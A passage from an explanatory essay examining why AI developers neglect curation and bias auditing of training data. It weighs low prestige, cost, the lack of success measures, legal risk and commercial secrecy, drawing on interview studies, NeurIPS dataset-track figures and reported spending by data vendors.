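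But demand for human experts is still growing, and the job losses in Kenya are not clear evidence of automation. More than 1,000 people there lost their jobs when Meta ended its contract with Sama, but WageIndicator doesn't say that software replaced them.

### Data cascades

The best-known evidence that developers undervalue data work is *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, by Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) at Google. The title quotes a developer of healthcare AI in India. Between May and July 2020, the researchers interviewed 53 people building AI for purposes such as detecting cancer, assessing loans and predicting landslides. Twenty-three worked in or on India, 16 in the United States, and 14 in East and West Africa.

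The researchers use the term "data cascade" for a problem with data that leads to further, compounding problems later in a project. In their sample, 92% of practitioners had met at least one cascade and 45.3% had met two or more. They found four types:

| Cause | Practitioners affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The physical world is messier than the training data | 54.7% | Bad weather moves a traffic camera, and the model stops detecting violations |
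| Developers know too little about the subject | 43.4% | A model sends wildlife patrols to the wrong places |
| The people who collect the data gain nothing from doing it well | 32.1% | Field staff forget to reset a GPS app, which records their position every hour instead of every five minutes |
| Organisations don't document what they share | 20.8% | Partners change the format of medical robotics data, and the team loses four months of it |

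The wildlife case, from India, shows how a cascade develops:

1. A team trained a model on records of past poaching to predict where poachers would strike next.
2. Most poaching attacks were missing from the records, but the team didn't know this.
3. The usual test, which checks a model against records held back from training, could not reveal the gap, because those records would have lacked the same attacks.
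4. The team deployed the model, and the patrollers said its predicted locations were wrong.
5. Only then did the developers work closely enough with the patrollers to learn what was missing.
6. By that time, the predictions risked concentrating a small number of patrols in some areas and leaving others open to poachers.

Talking with the patrollers at the start would probably have prevented all this. Sambasivan and colleagues found that most cascades were avoidable, but that developers tended to consult experts only after a model had failed. Some took two or three years to appear.

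The study is weaker evidence about chatbots. It predates ChatGPT, and only five of the 53 practitioners worked mainly on language. Most of them (74%) had to collect their own data, whereas language model developers can download more text than anyone could read. The 92% figure is self-reported, and the study's definition of a cascade is broad enough to include many problems caused by ordinary bad luck. The study also had no comparison group of teams that valued data work highly, so the researchers could not measure how many cascades such teams avoid.

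Outsiders discovered the damage done by C4's blocklist only after developers had trained models on the filtered data. One of C4's makers told Orr and Crawford that the team had used the list unchanged because editing it would have meant imposing their own beliefs about what was obscene. The same person called the filter "very poor and boneheaded" as a way to remove pornography.

Low prestige, cost, the lack of a clear measure of success, legal risk and commercial secrecy are plausible reasons why developers leave such faults in place. Besides Orr and Crawford's interviews, the most useful evidence comes from *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2024), which reports interviews with 30 people from universities and companies, all of whom had made at least one dataset meant to be fair.

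### Low prestige

Researchers seem to get less credit for work on data than for work on models. Practitioners told Sambasivan and colleagues that new models led to publications, citations and jobs, while improvements to data were hard to track or reward. One curator in the study by Zhao and colleagues called data "kind of a second-class citizen" in machine learning research.

Peer review can discourage people from reporting bias. A dataset maker told Orr and Crawford that authors who admit limitations are rejected more often, because reviewers copy the admissions into their reviews. Makers also treat publication as proof of quality. A creator of TweetEval, a collection of tests built from published datasets of tweets, said of those datasets, "we didn't even check for these kinds of biases". But publication is weak proof, since 11% of the 155 reviewers who answered a 2025 NeurIPS survey had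 judged datasets without looking at the data.

NeurIPS has tried to raise the status of this work by creating a separate track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021. Submissions to the track roughly doubled each year until 2024, when there were 1,820, but rose by only 10% in 2025, to 1,995. The main track received 21,575 that year, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), so about one submission in 12 went to the datasets track.

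Even there, most of the credit goes to work on tests. In 2025, 84% of the accepted papers introduced datasets as part of a benchmark or evaluation. Authors could fill in a standard form describing biases and sensitive content, but very few did.

For 2026, NeurIPS renamed the track "Evaluations & Datasets". A paper that releases a large dataset without explaining what claims the data supports may now fall outside the track's scope. This could make it harder to publish a plain training corpus, but audits of existing datasets and work on better curation are still welcome. The NeurIPS hosting guidelines also now require a minimal version of the form that authors had ignored.

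Low prestige is a poor explanation for the neglect in companies, where data work can make people rich. Li Kuan helped train Alibaba's Qwen models and prepare their training data, then founded a data company called UniPat. Less than a year later, the company was negotiating an investment that would value it at $2.5 billion, according to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). But investors are paying for data that improves a model's abilities, and there is no sign of a similar market for bias audits.

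### Cost and scale

Dataset makers often cite a lack of money and time. IKEA Assembly, a collection of videos of people building furniture, was meant to include equal numbers of men and women, but it ended up with more men than women because its makers were short of time and money and did not want to throw away recordings. One curator interviewed by Zhao and colleagues could not find enough medical experts to label X-rays, even at $75 to $100 an hour.

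The size of the datasets makes this neglect worse. A maker of C4 said that a dataset eventually becomes "too large to audit", at least by hand. Some of the people Orr and Crawford interviewed hoped that a large enough dataset would dilute harmful text. Size may help with random errors, but not with stereotypes, because a larger crawl brings in more copies of them.

Cost explains why nobody reads a whole corpus, but reading a sample is cheap. Suppose a developer chose 100 languages, dialects and communities, drew 300 pages for each, and had three people each spend a minute reading every page. This would take 1,500 hours and cost $75,000 at $50 an hour. Figures collected by the research group Epoch AI suggest that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing power to develop its models in 2025, about 55,000 times as much.

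Finding the readers could be harder than paying them. Some curators told Zhao and colleagues that they struggled to reach people in small or remote regions, and one said that some countries forbid employers to ask about the relevant personal characteristics. Acting on the results also takes more work than getting them, because the developer has to change the filters, train test models and perhaps give up some text. But these difficulties can't explain why a developer would skip languages and dialects for which readers are easy to find, such as African American English.

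### No clear measure of success

A developer who makes a corpus fairer may have no way to show it, whereas one who improves a model's mathematics can point to a higher test score. One curator told Zhao and colleagues that researchers use more than two dozen definitions of fairness. Another had built a dataset of images from many parts of the world but couldn't show that it was fairer than existing ones, because there was no fair dataset to compare it with.

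The team that built C4, for example, wanted a model that did well on standard tests. One member reasoned that these tests rarely mention sex, so deleting every page with a word on the list "probably doesn't hurt the model", which was correct by the team's own measure.

Companies look at data much more closely when they can measure the benefit. Huxiu reports that Chinese developers test purchased data by ablation, which means training one version of a model with a supplier's data and one without, then comparing the results. They blacklist suppliers whose data doesn't help and calculate the return on what they spend.

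This explanation is better supported than those based on prestige or cost, but it is incomplete. Until recently, AI companies had no objective test of a good financial analysis or a good advertisement either. They created tests, as ifeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes, and have paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write detailed criteria for good work. One copywriter joined several hundred people who wrote sample questions, ideal answers and long lists of what made each answer ideal. A company could pay Nigerian midwives to write criteria for advice in mixed Hausa and English in the same way. Nobody has paid for such a measure, so its absence is partly a result of neglect.

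People may find it harder to agree on fairness than on financial analysis. One curator told Zhao and colleagues that no definition of fairness would make everyone happy. But some of the most useful checks don't need one. For example, people who disagree about how a corpus should portray women can still agree that text labelled Shona should be in Shona.

### Legal risk

A developer might prefer not to know what is in a corpus, because knowledge can create a duty to act or provide evidence for a lawsuit. The interviews support this only indirectly, by showing lawyers restricting what dataset makers can release. Google's lawyers refused to let the C4 team publish the dataset, but allowed instructions for rebuilding it from public sources. Other makers had to publish links to images instead of the images. One curator in the study by Zhao and colleagues worked on a clinical dataset and then learned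 that French privacy law made it impossible to release.

None of the people quoted in either study describes avoiding a check for fear of what they might find. But people might not admit this to an interviewer, and the fear would be reasonable. By checking, a company could create a written record that its training data disadvantages some group, which it might then have to give to the other side's lawyers in an American lawsuit.

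Lawyers may also discourage people from choosing between sources. The maker of C4 said that Google did not want to be seen declaring some web content better than others. Such caution would favour crude automatic rules over human selection, because a company can present a rule as neutral.

For other kinds of content, legal risk has instead led developers to look. They search for child sexual abuse material because possessing it is a crime, and Anthropic says in its public summary for Claude Opus 5 that it filters out illegal content. The law gives developers a strong reason to look for illegal images but almost no reason to look for stereotypes in pretraining text. Legal risk is therefore probably a better explanation for why companies publish so little about bias than for why they would fail to look for it.

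### Commercial secrecy

Company secrecy makes it hard to tell whether this work is being neglected or done privately. Most of the people Orr and Crawford interviewed worked at universities and nonprofits, because company employees were generally reluctant to talk. The available accounts therefore contain the least information about the most important corpora. An engineer who fixes a serious skew in a company's data may be unable to publish the work, and so gets no credit for it outside the company.

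Secrecy also keeps information from people who could spot problems. Suppliers often refuse to tell dataset makers who their labellers are or what they earn, according to Zhao and colleagues, so the dataset makers can't check whether the people rating a dialect speak it. Labellers may also know little about the customer. The copywriter in ifeng's account later rated chatbot conversations, many apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising English. On the earlier project, managers had not told the workers whose model they were training or what it was for, so the workers couldn't have warned them if the instructions suited that purpose badly.

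Secrecy hides the problem and removes some of the pressure to fix it, but it probably isn't the original cause, because the makers of open datasets often haven't checked them for bias either. C4's makers left it to others to examine what the blocklist had removed, and LAION didn't analyse its captions. Jitsev, one of LAION-5B's makers, told Orr and Crawford that the team worried less about amplifying bias because its goal was to reproduce earlier results. IBM, meanwhile, can disclose a great deal about its data and still compete.

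### Spending on data that improves scores

Data work as a whole is well funded. Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with lawyers, doctors and other experts, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier. About 91% of it came from companies that build general-purpose models, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which relays a report by The Information. Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, so they received about $400 million in those six months. Its competitor Surge AI had revenue of about $1.2 billion in 2024, Huxiu reports, citing Forbes.

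Chinese developers are spending heavily too, though the estimates are rough. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* relays a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies alone. Huxiu puts China's core budget for advanced training data at no more than 2 billion yuan, or about $300 million. The two figures may cover different kinds of data. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia, according to Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, so it apparently expects the demand to last.

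Some individual items of training data are expensive. Huxiu reports that a single record of how a real user carried out a task costs 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, and a complete record of complex work with several tools costs around 10,000 yuan. For 10,000 yuan, a developer could pay someone $50 an hour to read about 1,800 web pages at a minute each.

Developers also curate pretraining text carefully when they expect it to improve scores. Reflection, for example, kept the Gopher rules from deleting most of its mathematics. Filtering can also be used for safety, as in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments on biological threats. The researchers could check the result by testing the models' remaining knowledge.

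This is strong evidence against the idea that AI companies neglect data in general. Sambasivan and colleagues described a field in which people gained prestige from working on models and saw data work as a chore. That may still be true in many universities and small applied projects, but it is no longer true of the leading laboratories. However, these laboratories mostly buy data for post-training, so their spending does not show how carefully they treat the pretraining corpus.

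### Curation, or checking for bias?

Developers pay for some kinds of data work and not others, but the work they neglect doesn't seem to be limited to checking for social bias. Most faults like the mislabelled Shona that Kreutzer and colleagues found had also gone unreported, although they had nothing to do with stereotypes or politics.

The neglect may depend more on who is affected. One curator told Zhao and colleagues about arguing with clients over people whose regions or languages had little data. The clients saw no reason to worry about the last 1% of their customers when the other 99% would be fine. By that reasoning, a model's mistakes in English mathematics get attention because they affect paying customers and lower a score that everyone compares, while poor performance in Hausa affects few paying customers and hardly any scores. Stereotypes about women affect far more customers,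 so if only market size mattered, companies would check for them thoroughly. They may do so, but their system cards suggest that they mostly test the finished model rather than the training data.

Four kinds of evidence could help to separate these possibilities:

- **Budgets.** If IBM or another developer broke down its spending on data processing by purpose, outsiders could see how much went into looking for bias.
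- **The lifespan of faults.** Researchers could list known faults in several corpora and record how long each one lasted before the makers fixed it. If developers neglect curation in general, faults that lower test scores should last about as long as those that don't. If they neglect only social bias, they should fix mislabelled Shona as quickly as broken mathematics.
- **New rules.** If good checks soon follow NeurIPS's new requirement and the EU's coming duty to examine the data behind high-risk systems, the main obstacle was probably a lack of incentive and not a lack of methods.
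- **New tests.** Someone could add a measure of how well models understand several dialects to the tests that developers use when choosing their filters. If the developers then changed the filters, this would suggest that the missing measure had been a large part of the problem.

There is already a hint of what the last experiment would find, because the Olmo team's mix of web topics changed with its choice of tests, without anyone having to persuade the team to value code more. A dialect score could change a corpus in the same way if the developer gave it enough weight.
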